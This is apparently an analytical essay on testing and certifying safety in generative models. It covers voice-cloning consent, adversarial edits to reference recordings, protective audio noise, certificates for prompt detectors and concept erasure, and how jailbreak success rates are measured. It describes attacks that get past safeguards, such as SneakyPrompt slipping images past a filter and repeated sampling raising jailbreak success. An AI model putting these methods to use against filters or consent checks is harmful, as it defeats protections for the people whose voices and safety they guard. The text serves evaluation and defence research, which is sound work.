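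At error rates this low, the recogniser's own mistakes matter. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists a word error rate of 2.14% for real human recordings on Seed-TTS-eval, worse than the 1.46% of the best model in its comparison. Some of the human errors may be slips by the readers, but clean synthetic speech is probably also easier for the recogniser to transcribe. An improvement of 0.06 percentage points is small next to that gap.

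Kim and colleagues also tested how models perform with different kinds of reference recording. They used 6,000 pairs of script and recording from 12 speech datasets. The table gives the word error rates for five of the eight models they compared.

| Model | Clean recordings | Noisy recordings | Unscripted conversation | Expressive speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raon-OpenTTS-1B | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
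| CosyVoice 3 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| VoxCPM | 2.2% | 3.4% | 43.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.4% | 4.6% | 79.1% | 5.8% |
| F5-TTS | 2.2% | 3.8% | 136.0% | 3.5% |

Ordinary background noise did little harm, but recordings of real meetings made some models almost useless, for reasons that aren't clear. A smaller Raon model with the same size and design as F5-TTS had an error rate of only 5.8% on conversation, which suggests that its larger and more varied training data helped. But another version, trained on 47,000 hours from a single collection that was also used to train F5-TTS, had an error rate of just 7.4%. Part of F5-TTS's error rate may come from the speech recogniser, since Kim and colleagues discarded outputs with rates above 100% in a related experiment as recogniser hallucinations.

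The test also changes both inputs at once. Each script comes from the same collection as the recording, so a model given a meeting recording also gets a sentence from a meeting. To measure the effect of r alone, a tester would have to change the recordings while keeping the scripts fixed.

None of these results involves an adversary. The testers sample scripts and recordings from existing collections and report an average, rather than searching for the most damaging input. Word error rate also counts every word equally, whereas an adversary would target the most important words. If a model drops "not" from a 1,000-word medicine leaflet that warns patients not to drink alcohol, it still has an excellent error rate of 0.1%.

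In a definition of adversarial robustness, word error rate works best as the usefulness condition. It rules out a model that returns only silence, because silence misses every word and so has an error rate of 100%.

### Content: a faithful reader reads everything

Suppose a policy prohibits a set P of scripts, and a text-to-speech model reads whatever it receives with perfect accuracy. The probability of prohibited output is then 1 for every script t in P, and the model can lower it only by refusing the script or reading it badly. An image model that receives a description of a wound still has to draw the wound, and may fail. A speech model's input already contains the prohibited words, so on scripts in P, reading more accurately improves the usual measure of quality but reduces resistance to prohibited output.

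Text-to-speech models are built to read text aloud, so a model can behave the same way whether it is being used legitimately or misused. A script containing a racist threat might come from a novelist making an audiobook, a blind person whose screen reader is reading a message they received, a journalist preparing a report on a trial, or someone who wants to post anonymous abuse. All four can submit the same text and receive the same recording.

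A rule for refusal therefore has to come from a policy, and the right policy depends on the product. A screen reader should probably read everything, because a refusal would keep a blind person from knowing what someone has said to them. A website that lets anonymous visitors make clips in dozens of voices has much better reasons to refuse. The same refusal rate could be far too high for the screen reader and too low for the website, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing the policy.

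The policy also has to cover how the model says the words. In an example from King, a speaker can stress any one of the three words in "I like apples", and each choice suggests a different meaning. Depending on the delivery, "I know where you live" can be a friend's offer of a lift or a threat. A model given the same script twice might sound friendly in one sample and menacing in the next, and a judge who sees only the transcript can't tell which is which.

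Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, tested five commercial systems and found that their safeguards often failed to prevent harmful speech. Moderating the text that the models produced alongside the audio caught 57% to 93% of the cases. A provider that wanted to use such a check would also need to know how often it blocks legitimate scripts, and that rate could be quite different for a company that sells crime audiobooks than for one that sells satellite navigation.

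### Voice: the same recording can be permitted or prohibited

Voice cloning means making a synthetic voice from a fairly small amount of someone's speech. King says that in the most common version, at least in research, the model needs only a short sample when it is used and no further training. He says the term probably comes from a project that made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak.

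Suppose a woman with the disease makes a recording r while she can still talk. Years later she types "Please send the money to my sister", and her device reads the sentence in her old voice. A fraudster who has a copy of r could type the same sentence into the same model. If the model used the same random numbers both times, the two outputs would be identical in every sample, even though only hers is permitted.

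A function s(y) always returns the same value for the same waveform, so the success criterion for this threat cannot depend on the audio alone. Better classifiers would not help, and neither would a perfect deepfake detector, because the woman's recording and the fraudster's are both synthetic.

The criterion needs a record of consent as an additional input. Let a(p, u, t) equal 1 if person p has agreed that user u may make p's voice say t, and 0 otherwise. Then

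s(y, u, t) = 1 if the voice in y matches some person p for whom a(p, u, t) = 0.

Consent depends on t because people often agree to some uses and not others. An actor might license their voice for audiobooks but not for political adverts. Consent can also end, so an output that was acceptable last year may be prohibited today, and a complete record would include dates.

A text-to-speech system can't check the words and the voice separately. "I am resigning as chief executive" is harmless in a stranger's voice, and a chief executive may have agreed to let a company use her voice for training videos. If the system generates that sentence in her voice, the words pass a check for prohibited words and she has given some form of consent, but the recording could move a share price.

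**Whose voice counts.** The phrase "some person p" sets a demanding standard because, among billions of people, a voice that a designer meant to belong to nobody may still sound like somebody. King describes voice anonymisation tools that replace a speaker's voice with that of a real person from a database, which he classes as impersonation rather than anonymisation. A tester can avoid the difficulty by counting only imitations of the intended victim, but then the test leaves out people whom the system imitates by accident.

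Researchers usually measure how similar two voices are with a speaker encoder, a model that turns a recording into a list of numbers (an embedding) that describes the voice. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, with a maximum of 1. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a voice as cloned if its similarity to the real speaker exceeds 0.25.

That number is specific to the encoder they used. With a different encoder, Kim and colleagues report a similarity of 0.734 for real human recordings on Seed-TTS-eval and 0.749 for their own model's imitations. The imitations are unlikely to be more like the speaker than real recordings are, so the model is probably also copying features of the particular reference recording, such as the microphone or the room, which the encoder picks up. A similarity score therefore only approximates speaker identity.

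A threat model for voice imitation should specify whether the adversary needs to deceive a person or an automated voice check, because a clone might pass one and fail the other. In 2019, fraudsters used a clone of a German chief executive's voice to persuade an energy executive in Britain to transfer €220,000. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and several larger ones. The 2019 clone had to deceive a person on the telephone, whereas a thief who wants to get past a bank's automated voice check has to deceive the bank's software, which has its own encoder and threshold.

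### An approved list in place of consent

OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* lists "unauthorized voice generation" among the risks the company evaluated before it released the model's voice mode. GPT-4o can imitate voices it hears, and the risk doesn't depend on a hostile user. In a passage that Futurism quoted, OpenAI wrote that in rare cases during testing the model had unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

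OpenAI's working definition of "unauthorized" avoids the question of consent. The company restricts the model to a few preset voices, and a separate classifier checks whether the output uses "a voice that's different from our approved list", according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*. In the notation above, OpenAI has replaced a(p, u, t) with a fixed list L, and the criterion becomes

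s(y) = 1 if the voice in y is not in L.

Whether a model follows a rule that limits it to preset voices depends only on the audio, because the list of voices is the same for every user and script. If everyone whose voice is on the list has consented, the rule also prevents most imitation of people who haven't. The rule makes sense for an assistant that needs only a few voices.

The rule achieves this by also prohibiting a lot of harmless output. A woman who has lost her voice can't have the assistant speak in it, even with her signed consent. Being on the list also doesn't make a voice acceptable, since a preset voice may resemble someone who was never asked for permission. A voice-cloning company can't use the rule at all, because its customers expect to add voices of their own.

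OpenAI reported that its system caught "100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice" in internal tests, according to an article shared on Readwise. The strength of this result depends on what OpenAI counts as meaningful and how many deviations it tested. If it tested 300, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%. DailyAI reports that OpenAI still described unintentional voice generation as a weakness of the model, and that its safety behaviour became less robust when the incoming audio was noisy or contained echoes. Handling poor recordings well, which speech engineers treat as a quality issue, can therefore affect safety too.

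Conversational models also make it harder to say which audio counts as the reference recording. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen and respond continuously instead of waiting for the user to finish. The user's voice can be part of such a model's input at any point in the conversation, even though the user never chose to supply a sample for imitation. A threat model for these systems has to treat everything the microphone picks up, including a television or another person in the room, as a possible r.

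### Sabotage: altered reference recordings

A norm ball can limit the changes to r, as it does for images, so that a listener still hears the same voice. Stability then requires two things of the output y when the model receives the script t and a slightly altered recording r′:

- the words of y still match t, with a word error rate below a stated limit
- the voice of y still matches the voice in the original recording r, with a speaker similarity above a stated limit.

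Both should hold with at least a stated probability, since y is a random draw.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined the voice requirement in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System*. Their adversary has white-box access to the speaker encoder and may change each sample of the recording by up to 5% of the recording's peak amplitude. The attack succeeds if the altered recording's embedding is most similar to that of a chosen target speaker. Without a defence, two standard attack methods succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on both a conventional speech model and a newer one built around a language model.

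The altered recording is useful to an attacker when somebody checks r first. Without a check, an attacker who already has a recording of the target could simply submit that. Suppose a service asks customers to record themselves, and an employee listens to confirm that the voice is the customer's. The employee hears the customer but the model imitates the target, so the consent form is genuine but covers the wrong person. An attacker could also sabotage another customer's recording so that that customer's assistant or audiobook comes out in a stranger's voice.

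Li and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. Adversarial training retrains the encoder on altered recordings labelled with the correct speaker. Purification leaves the encoder unchanged and uses a diffusion model to clean each recording before it reaches the encoder. The diffusion model adds random noise, then removes it, ideally along with the adversary's change. The table gives results for the conventional model under the stronger attack. The last column is the encoder's error rate when it compares unaltered recordings.

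| Defence | Matched the target | Matched the original speaker | Errors on ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.96% |
| Training on the weaker attack | 38% | 62% | 2.35% |
| Training on the stronger attack | 4% | 96% | 4.63% |
| Purification | 2% | 84% | 0.96% |

Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training, but it made the encoder nearly five times as likely to confuse ordinary speakers. Training on the weaker attack gave much less protection against the stronger one. Purification stopped almost every impersonation without making the encoder worse at telling ordinary speakers apart, but in 14% of cases the cleaned recording matched neither the target nor the original speaker. Those cases are failures for an adversary who needs one particular voice, but successes for one who only wants a customer's audiobook to sound wrong.

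The generated speech shows the same pattern. Without an attack, the conventional model's output had a similarity of 0.37 to the speaker in the reference recording. Under the stronger attack, similarity to that speaker fell to 0.02 and similarity to the target speaker rose to 0.31, so the model imitated the wrong person almost as well as it usually imitates the right one. Purification reduced similarity to the target to 0.04 but restored only 0.15 of the similarity to the original speaker.

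These experiments are early work. To save computing time, Li and colleagues allowed fairly large changes to the recordings, so listeners might notice some of them. Purification also damages normal speech, so the researchers added a detector that sends only suspicious recordings to be purified. It recognised every altered recording of the types it had trained on, but they left unfamiliar attacks for later work. An adaptive attack would try to fool both the detector and the encoder.

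Since then, cloning has become the more pressing threat, at least for voice authentication. Kamel and colleagues, whose survey now covers work up to March 2026, conclude that small adversarial changes to a recording work well for an attacker with full access to the model but often fail once a loudspeaker plays the recording into a microphone. Cloned voices succeed without any access to the model. An attacker doesn't need a loudspeaker when a speech service accepts uploaded files, so the threat Li and colleagues studied remains relevant there.

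### When the speaker alters the recording

Just as artists add protective noise to their pictures, speakers can add noise to their recordings before putting them online, so that a model that uses the recordings produces a poor imitation of their voice.

*SafeSpeech* sets out a threat model for this case. The cloner can download the protected recordings but not the originals. They may use any speech model, fine-tune it on the recordings, try to remove the protective noise, and restore the model if training goes wrong. The speaker can change only the audio, by at most 8/255, and doesn't know which model the cloner will use. Zhang and colleagues want the clone to sound unlike the speaker and to be too poor in quality to use. They argue that a clear recording in the wrong voice would still help a fraudster hide their own identity.

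A model learns by reducing its errors, so it learns very little from a recording on which its error is already small. SafeSpeech exploits this by running a stand-in speech model and adjusting the noise until that model's output closely matches the protected recording, so there seems to be nothing left to learn. It also adjusts the noise to push the stand-in's output towards random static. Two further terms in the objective keep the protected recording pleasant enough for people to listen to.

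The main experiment fine-tuned the BERT-VITS2 model on one speaker's recordings. The table shows how the clone changed when the cloner processed the protected recordings before fine-tuning. Speech counts as cloned if its similarity exceeds 0.25.

| Recordings used for training | Similarity to the speaker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.604 | 24% |
| Protected | 0.204 | 100% |
| Protected, then cleaned with a diffusion model | 0.227 | 86% |
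| Protected, then saved as MP3 | 0.261 | 94% |
| Protected, then cleaned with DEMUCS, a denoising model | 0.284 | 57% |

The protection clearly works against a cloner who doesn't try to remove it. In a survey of 80 people, listeners rated the quality of clones from unprotected recordings at 4.7 out of 5 and clones from protected ones at 1.1. The protection worked less well when the cloner tried to remove it. Zhang and colleagues describe the speech after DEMUCS as dissimilar to the original, but its similarity score of 0.284 is above their own threshold. The score after MP3 compression, which many websites apply automatically, is also above it. The word error rates are still high, so these clones would be hard to use for a long message, but a fraudster may need only one short sentence to come out well.

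The averages also hide variation between clips, datasets and models. With a mean similarity of 0.204, many individual clips could still score above 0.25. On a second collection, with 18 speakers, the mean was above the threshold for two of the five fine-tuned models. StyleTTS 2, one of the two, reached 0.267 with a word error rate of 17%, so its clones were recognisable by the paper's measure and mostly intelligible. Among five models that clone from a single sample without fine-tuning, similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094 for F5-TTS but only to 0.301 for FishSpeech.

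Protection also degrades the speaker's own recordings. Nearly all listeners (98%) thought that the protected and original recordings came from the same person, but they rated the naturalness of the protected ones at 3.2 out of 5, which a podcaster might not accept. Halving the permitted noise would make the recordings sound better, but it weakened the protection, raising similarity after fine-tuning from 0.204 to 0.302.

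Li and colleagues treat purification as a defence because it removes changes that an adversary made to a customer's recording, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as an attack because it removes changes that a speaker made to protect their own. The two kinds of noise can be equally small, and a speech model that is robust to one will tend to be robust to the other. Requiring models to be stable under every small change to r would therefore protect customers from saboteurs but also help cloners defeat tools like SafeSpeech. To treat the two cases differently, a system would need information about who altered the recording and whether the voice was theirs.

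## What formal guarantees have proved

A certificate is a bound on failure, proved or established with stated confidence, for a whole set of inputs. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a certificate gives a lower bound on a model's true robustness, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound.

A certificate needs a set of inputs, a test of whether an output is a failure, and an argument that extends the result from the examined inputs to the whole set. The argument can be a proof that holds for each input, or it can be statistical, like ProTIP's guarantee for misspelled prompts. A statistical argument bounds only how often failures occur under a stated sampling method.

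Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which are language models that label a prompt as harmful or safe. Their certificates guarantee that no prompt differing from a given harmful prompt in at most d tokens (words or pieces of words) will score below the detector's threshold. They use randomised smoothing, in which the detector scores many copies of the prompt, each with some tokens replaced at random, and averages the scores. If two prompts differ in only one token, their random copies overlap heavily, so their averages can't be far apart. On AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, this protected the verdict of a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens.

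An image service could use such a detector to screen prompts before they reach its generator. The certificate would not cover prompts in which an adversary has rewritten the whole sentence, or harmful prompts that the detector misses even when they are unaltered.

### No failures in 1,000 samples

Statistical certificates are easier to obtain and easier to misread. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts independently from a fixed distribution and generates one picture from each, and none of the pictures is gory. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

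(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

If the failure rate were above 0.3%, at least 95% of such tests would have found a failure. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of samples, so a bound of 0.03% requires about 10,000 samples with no failures.

A 0.3% rate is not very reassuring for a heavy user. Someone who generates 1,000 images at that rate will get three gory ones on average and has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

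The bound gives even less protection against an adversary, who can choose a rare bad prompt instead of drawing from the tester's distribution. If 1 in 1,000 prompts always produces gore, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the tester will then correctly report a bound of 0.3%.

The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper bound from 1,000 apparently clean pictures rises to 0.6%.

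### Erasing a concept

Attempts to certify image generators against prohibited output have concentrated on concept erasure, which edits a model's weights to suppress chosen content. Common targets are sexual or violent content, particular artists' styles, and celebrities' faces. Because the edit is in the weights, people who download the model can't simply switch it off as they could a filter.

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven erasure methods. One, Concept Ablation, trains the model to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it would to "cat". Another, UCE, calculates new weights for the layers through which the text influences the picture, while trying to preserve the model's responses to other concepts. UCE took about 15 seconds per concept on one graphics processor, and ESD, which retrains the model to steer away from the concept, took about two hours.

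None of these methods guarantees that the concept is gone. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain that the edits are approximate and affect only part of the model, which makes it hard to derive mathematically how the edited model will respond to prompts related to the concept. They also show that testing a model with attacks is a poor substitute for a guarantee. When they increased the number of attack queries from 100 to 10,000, the success rate against a model edited with UCE rose from 0% to 65% and was still climbing.

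### A guarantee around one picture

Das and colleagues certified a filter, Espresso, instead of an edited model. Espresso uses CLIP to compare each finished picture's embedding with the embeddings of two phrases, one for the banned concept and one for an acceptable counterpart, such as "R2D2" and "robot", or "violence" and "peaceful". It then computes a confidence g, between 0 and 1, that the picture shows the banned concept. If g exceeds a threshold Γ, Espresso replaces the picture.

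The theorem concerns a picture that the filter already flags. Let x be its embedding and ‖x‖ the length of that embedding. In a slightly simplified form, the theorem states that the filter will also flag x + δ for every change δ with

‖δ‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · 2(g − Γ) / (τ + 2(g − Γ)).

τ is a scaling factor, equal to 100 in CLIP. The proof finds the fastest rate at which g can fall as the embedding moves, and from this the shortest distance over which g could drop to Γ.

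The certified distance is always tiny. Even if the filter is completely certain (g = 1) and the threshold is 0.5, the formula gives 1/101 of the embedding's length. Das and colleagues measured an average length of 17, so the guarantee for a typical picture could reach at most about 0.17. In their experiments it stayed below 0.15, or about 0.9% of the length (they give 0.8%). They call the bound loose because acceptable and unacceptable pictures were at least 7 apart, more than 40 times as far. It is loose partly because the proof assumes that confidence falls at the steepest possible rate everywhere. Where g is 0.99, confidence changes with the similarity scores at only about 1/25 of that rate.

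The bound covers some potential attacks. Das and colleagues found changes to the embedding as small as 0.028 that could flip the verdict of a version of the filter without their extra training. But an attacker would still need a prompt that produced the altered embedding, and the picture would have to show the banned content.

The certified set is a small ball around one picture's embedding, so it doesn't contain any prompts. The guarantee applies to a prompt only when the embedding of its picture is within about 0.15 of the embedding of a picture the filter has already flagged. Two pictures from the same prompt could easily be further apart than that.

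Das and colleagues argue that Espresso is more robust in practice than the bound suggests, because real adversaries control only the prompt and can't edit embeddings directly. Their argument is only partly convincing. An adversary can't easily move an embedding by a precise amount, but a new prompt can move it any distance, including far beyond the certified ball. In their tests, an attack called SneakyPrompt got 40% of nude pictures and 70% of disturbing ones past the filter. These results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover those prompts.

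The theorem guarantees that the filter's verdict is stable, even if the verdict is wrong. If Espresso mistakes an ordinary robot for R2D2, it will provably make the same mistake on nearly identical pictures. If it misses a violent picture, the theorem gives no guarantee for that picture. Even without an attack, Espresso missed 14% of nude pictures, 20% of violent ones, 42% of hateful ones and 53% of disturbing ones.

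### Making the picture independent of the concept

SCORE, an erasure method from Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, comes with a much more ambitious claim. Let C be 1 if the prompt contains the erased concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the resulting picture. The mutual information I(C; X) measures how much the picture helps someone guess C. It is zero exactly when

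P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0),

which means that prompts with the concept and prompts without it produce the same distribution of pictures.

SCORE trains two networks against each other to reach this goal. A discriminator predicts C from pictures, and the generator is trained to make those predictions fail. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the mutual information is zero. That part of the theory is sound. Fu and colleagues conclude from it that no rewording of a prompt can bring the concept back.

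They also give a bound for imperfect erasure, where e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator:

I(C; X) ≤ log( 1 / (1 − 2e) ).

This formula is wrong as printed. Fu and colleagues write that the leakage vanishes as e approaches 0.5, but the right-hand side goes to infinity there. At e = 0, where every picture reveals whether the prompt contained the concept, the formula gives a leakage of zero. For equally common classes, a correct bound is

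I(C; X) ≤ 1 − 2e bits,

which falls from one bit at e = 0 to zero at e = 0.5. If the best discriminator is wrong 45% of the time, for example, the picture reveals at most 0.1 bits about C.

The error in the formula is easy to repair, but the theory also depends on assumptions that don't hold for a trained network.

**The discriminator has to be the best possible one.** A trained discriminator may fail because the concept is gone or because the discriminator is weak. Fu and colleagues cite a standard result from learning theory to argue that if the trained discriminator is at chance, the best possible one must be close to chance too. But such results relate a discriminator's error on a sample to its error on new pictures, and don't rule out a better discriminator. SCORE can also go wrong this way if its failure test is faulty. For example, if the discriminator can't detect small dogs in the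 background, the generator can defeat it and keep drawing them.

**Independence holds on average over prompts.** Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with the word "dog" and 1,000 without it. In each group, 999 prompts produce an empty lawn and one produces a dog. The dog prompt in the second group might be "a four-legged pet that barks". Both groups have the same distribution of pictures, so I(C; X) is zero, but an adversary who uses either dog-producing prompt gets a dog every time.

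A lemma by Fu and colleagues is supposed to exclude this. It assumes that adversarial prompts have the same P(X | C) as ordinary ones. But the generator receives the whole prompt, so changing the prompts can change P(X | C). The assumption would hold if every prompt within a group gave the same distribution of pictures, but independence would then mean that all prompts gave the same distribution, making the generator useless.

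**Independence and absence are different properties.** A model that adds a dog to 30% of its pictures, whatever the prompt, has zero mutual information but still draws dogs. A model that never draws dogs can also have nonzero mutual information. If prompts about dogs mention parks more often than other prompts do, its pictures of parks without dogs still reveal something about C.

**The guarantee requires training to reach the ideal solution.** The convergence theorem assumes an optimal discriminator at every step. The actual training ran for 8,000 steps and changed about 5% of the weights. It also included a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts, so the theorem doesn't cover the full training objective.

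The theory would apply to every prompt if its assumptions held, but Fu and colleagues don't show that they hold for the trained models, so it doesn't certify any real prompt. In tests, jailbreaks succeeded 2.3% of the time against their method, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% against two earlier methods, ANT and MACE. These rates only measure the attacks tested, and Fu and colleagues concede that new paraphrases or combinations of concepts may still bring back traces of an erased concept. Even if an erased concept never appeared in ordinary outputs, that wouldn't prove the model had lost it. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) restored some erased concepts by changing the model's internal activations.

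### Sampling the neighbourhood of a concept

Mansi and colleagues offer a statistical bound that someone can calculate for an actual edited model. For each concept, they start with 600 prompts about it and repeat the following steps many times:

1. Encode a prompt, then shift the encoding by a random distance along a single direction associated with the concept.
2. Use a text classifier to check whether the shifted encoding still expresses the concept.
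3. If it does, generate a picture from it with fresh random noise.
4. Use a picture classifier to check whether the concept appears.

The random distances lie near the point where the text classifier's output label changes. The procedure uses about 138,000 shifted encodings and 12,270 pictures per concept. It took 25 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 114 minutes for the slowest attack in the study.

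The upper bound on leakage, the probability that the concept appears, is a sum. Mansi and colleagues work through the sum for violent content in SDXL-Turbo before any erasure, at 99% confidence:

| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Shifted encodings that no longer seemed to express violence | 26.8% |
| Pictures that seemed to show violence | 15.8% |
| Error rate of the text classifier | 13.4% |
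| Error rate of the picture classifier | 13.7% |
| Margins for sampling error | 4.0% |
| Total | 73.7% |

Only 15.8 of the 73.7 percentage points come from pictures that the classifier labeled violent. The proof cautiously assumes that every encoding in the top row would have led to a violent picture. This assumption keeps the bound valid but makes it much higher than the observed rate.

Mansi and colleagues then applied six erasure methods to two models and compared the bounds with the results of three attacks. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over 10 artistic styles, 3 kinds of unsafe content or 10 celebrities.

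| Erasure method and model | Erased concepts | Highest attack success rate | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, SD-Turbo | Styles | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| UCE, SD-Turbo | Unsafe content | 48.3% | 49.2% |
| SSD, SD-Turbo | Celebrities | 13.3% | 65.2% |
| ESD, SDXL-Turbo | Celebrities | 10.8% | 54.2% |
| MACE, SD-Turbo | Styles | 50.2% | 42.7% |

The bound was higher than every attack's success rate in 32 of 36 comparisons. Mansi and colleagues interpret the large gaps, such as those for celebrities, as risks that the attacks missed, but an upper bound can't show that a risk exists. The 65.2% bound for SSD is compatible with a true rate of 60%, 10% or zero, and part of it may come from the cautious assumption or from the classifiers' errors.

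In the other four comparisons, an attack did better than the bound. This doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only the sampled set, because the attack prompts weren't in that set. The set consists of points on 600 short lines, one for each starting prompt, in a space where each SDXL-Turbo encoding has 77 × 2,048 numbers. Most points on those lines probably don't correspond to any text. A misspelling, a translation or an indirect description of a celebrity will usually fall outside the set.

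Mansi and colleagues call the successful attack prompts unrealistic because they have almost no readable meaning. This defence is reasonable only if the threat model excludes hostile users.

The bound is also an average within the set. Mansi and colleagues write that it holds "uniformly over the concept neighbourhood", but their definition is a probability over random shifts and random noise. A single shift could therefore produce the concept every time without violating the bound.

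Even the average depends on the 600 starting prompts. The 138,000 random shifts are independent, which is enough to estimate the average for those prompts. The estimate is less precise for new prompts of the same kind, because the test sampled only 600. Applying the same inequality to 600 independent prompts gives sampling margins that total about 29 percentage points instead of 4. The starting prompts also aren't a sample of what users type. For styles and celebrities, a language model wrote them by paraphrasing templates such as "An image of" followed by the person's name.

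This certificate accounts for errors in the failure test better than the other two because it adds the classifiers' measured error rates to the bound. That works only if the classifiers make errors at those same rates on the encodings and pictures in the test. The shifted encodings lie near the text classifier's decision boundary, where it is most likely to be wrong. Nobody can read an encoding that matches no text, so its correct label is also unclear. The picture classifier has a similar problem if erasure leaves half-recognisable faces.

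Some of the low bounds are hard to reconcile with the formula. The sampling margins alone add up to 4%, so the 5.1% bound for UCE leaves 1.1% for both classifiers' errors and both observed rates. Elsewhere, Mansi and colleagues report overall error rates of about 6% and 7% for the two classifiers on SD-Turbo. The classifiers may have been far more accurate on artistic styles, but the paper doesn't give their error rates by concept.

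### What a speech certificate would have to cover

A certificate for a text-to-speech model would need to treat the script and the reference recording separately.

If a text-to-speech system refuses every script that contains a word on a list, it is easy to prove that the model never receives that word in that spelling. But different spellings can sound the same, so a useful certificate would have to cover every script that produces the prohibited speech, which is a much larger set than the list.

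For recordings, randomised smoothing is a natural candidate because a recording, like a picture, is a continuous signal. The system would add random noise to many copies of the recording and take a vote on whose voice it is. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the correct speaker wins with probability p. The standard result then guarantees the verdict against any change whose total Euclidean length is below

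σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 99%, this is about 2.33σ.

The attack that Li and colleagues tested could change each sample by up to 5% of the recording's peak amplitude. A three-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 48,000 samples, so changing every sample by 5% gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √48,000, or about 11, in units of peak amplitude. To guarantee robustness to a change that large, σ would have to be about 4.7. The added noise would then typically be several times larger than the peak amplitude, and no speaker encoder could identify anyone through it.

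With a more realistic σ of 0.05, the guarantee would cover changing every sample by only about 0.05% of the peak, roughly a hundredth of what the attack allowed. This calculation rules out only the simplest form of smoothing, and a method that uses the structure of speech might do better.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would cover only the encoder's decision about whose voice is in the recording, not whether that person consented.

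## What prompt-attack tests show and do not show

Existing certificates for image generators don't cover the full range of prompts that people can type, so most claims about resistance to prohibited output rest on tests. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Testers often summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target requests, that a judge counts as successful. Two such rates can measure different things even when they look comparable.

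### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack tests with medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients who took a new drug were alive after three years, compared with 40% of those who took the old one. These percentages describe the people in the trial. A doctor wants to know about future patients, so she treats the percentages as estimates for a larger population.

An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an unknown probability,

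α = Pr[ s(y, g) = 1 ].

Here g is a harmful request drawn from a stated distribution, y is the output the adversary obtains under stated conditions, and s is the success criterion. A test that changes the distribution, the conditions or the criterion estimates a different α.

Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison of two rates meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate must accurately estimate its own probability.

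A prompt-attack test can be invalid because its requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study of language models and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses.

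It can also fail because of the judge. In another study they cite, Claude Haiku had a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% against 40%) but a higher one under a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%).

### One attempt or many

Some published comparisons of attacks lack coherence because they count attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that tested two attacks on the same language model and reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 responses to each request, and a scoring program passed the most promising one to the judge. The older attack submitted a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

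Converting a single-attempt success rate into a many-attempt rate requires knowing how the success rate varies across requests. The table shows three hypothetical systems, each with a single-attempt rate of 5%, and the share of requests that succeed at least once if attempts are independent.

| How success is spread | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
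| Half the requests never succeed, and half succeed 10% of the time | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| One request in 20 always succeeds, and the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes for a given single-attempt success rate. Repeated attempts help the adversary most when every request is equally likely to succeed, and not at all when each request either always succeeds or always fails. A 5% success rate in one attempt could therefore correspond to anything from 5% to 64% in 20 attempts.

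Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with two Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of settings, which included temperature, a control on how random the model's choice of words is. With a single response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted an attack as successful if at least one of the 49 responses succeeded, the rate increased with temperature.

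This happens because a higher temperature spreads success over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance on each attempt, which adds up to a large chance over 49 attempts. The original study's conclusion that some settings make models more vulnerable is therefore true for many attempts but mostly untrue for a single one.

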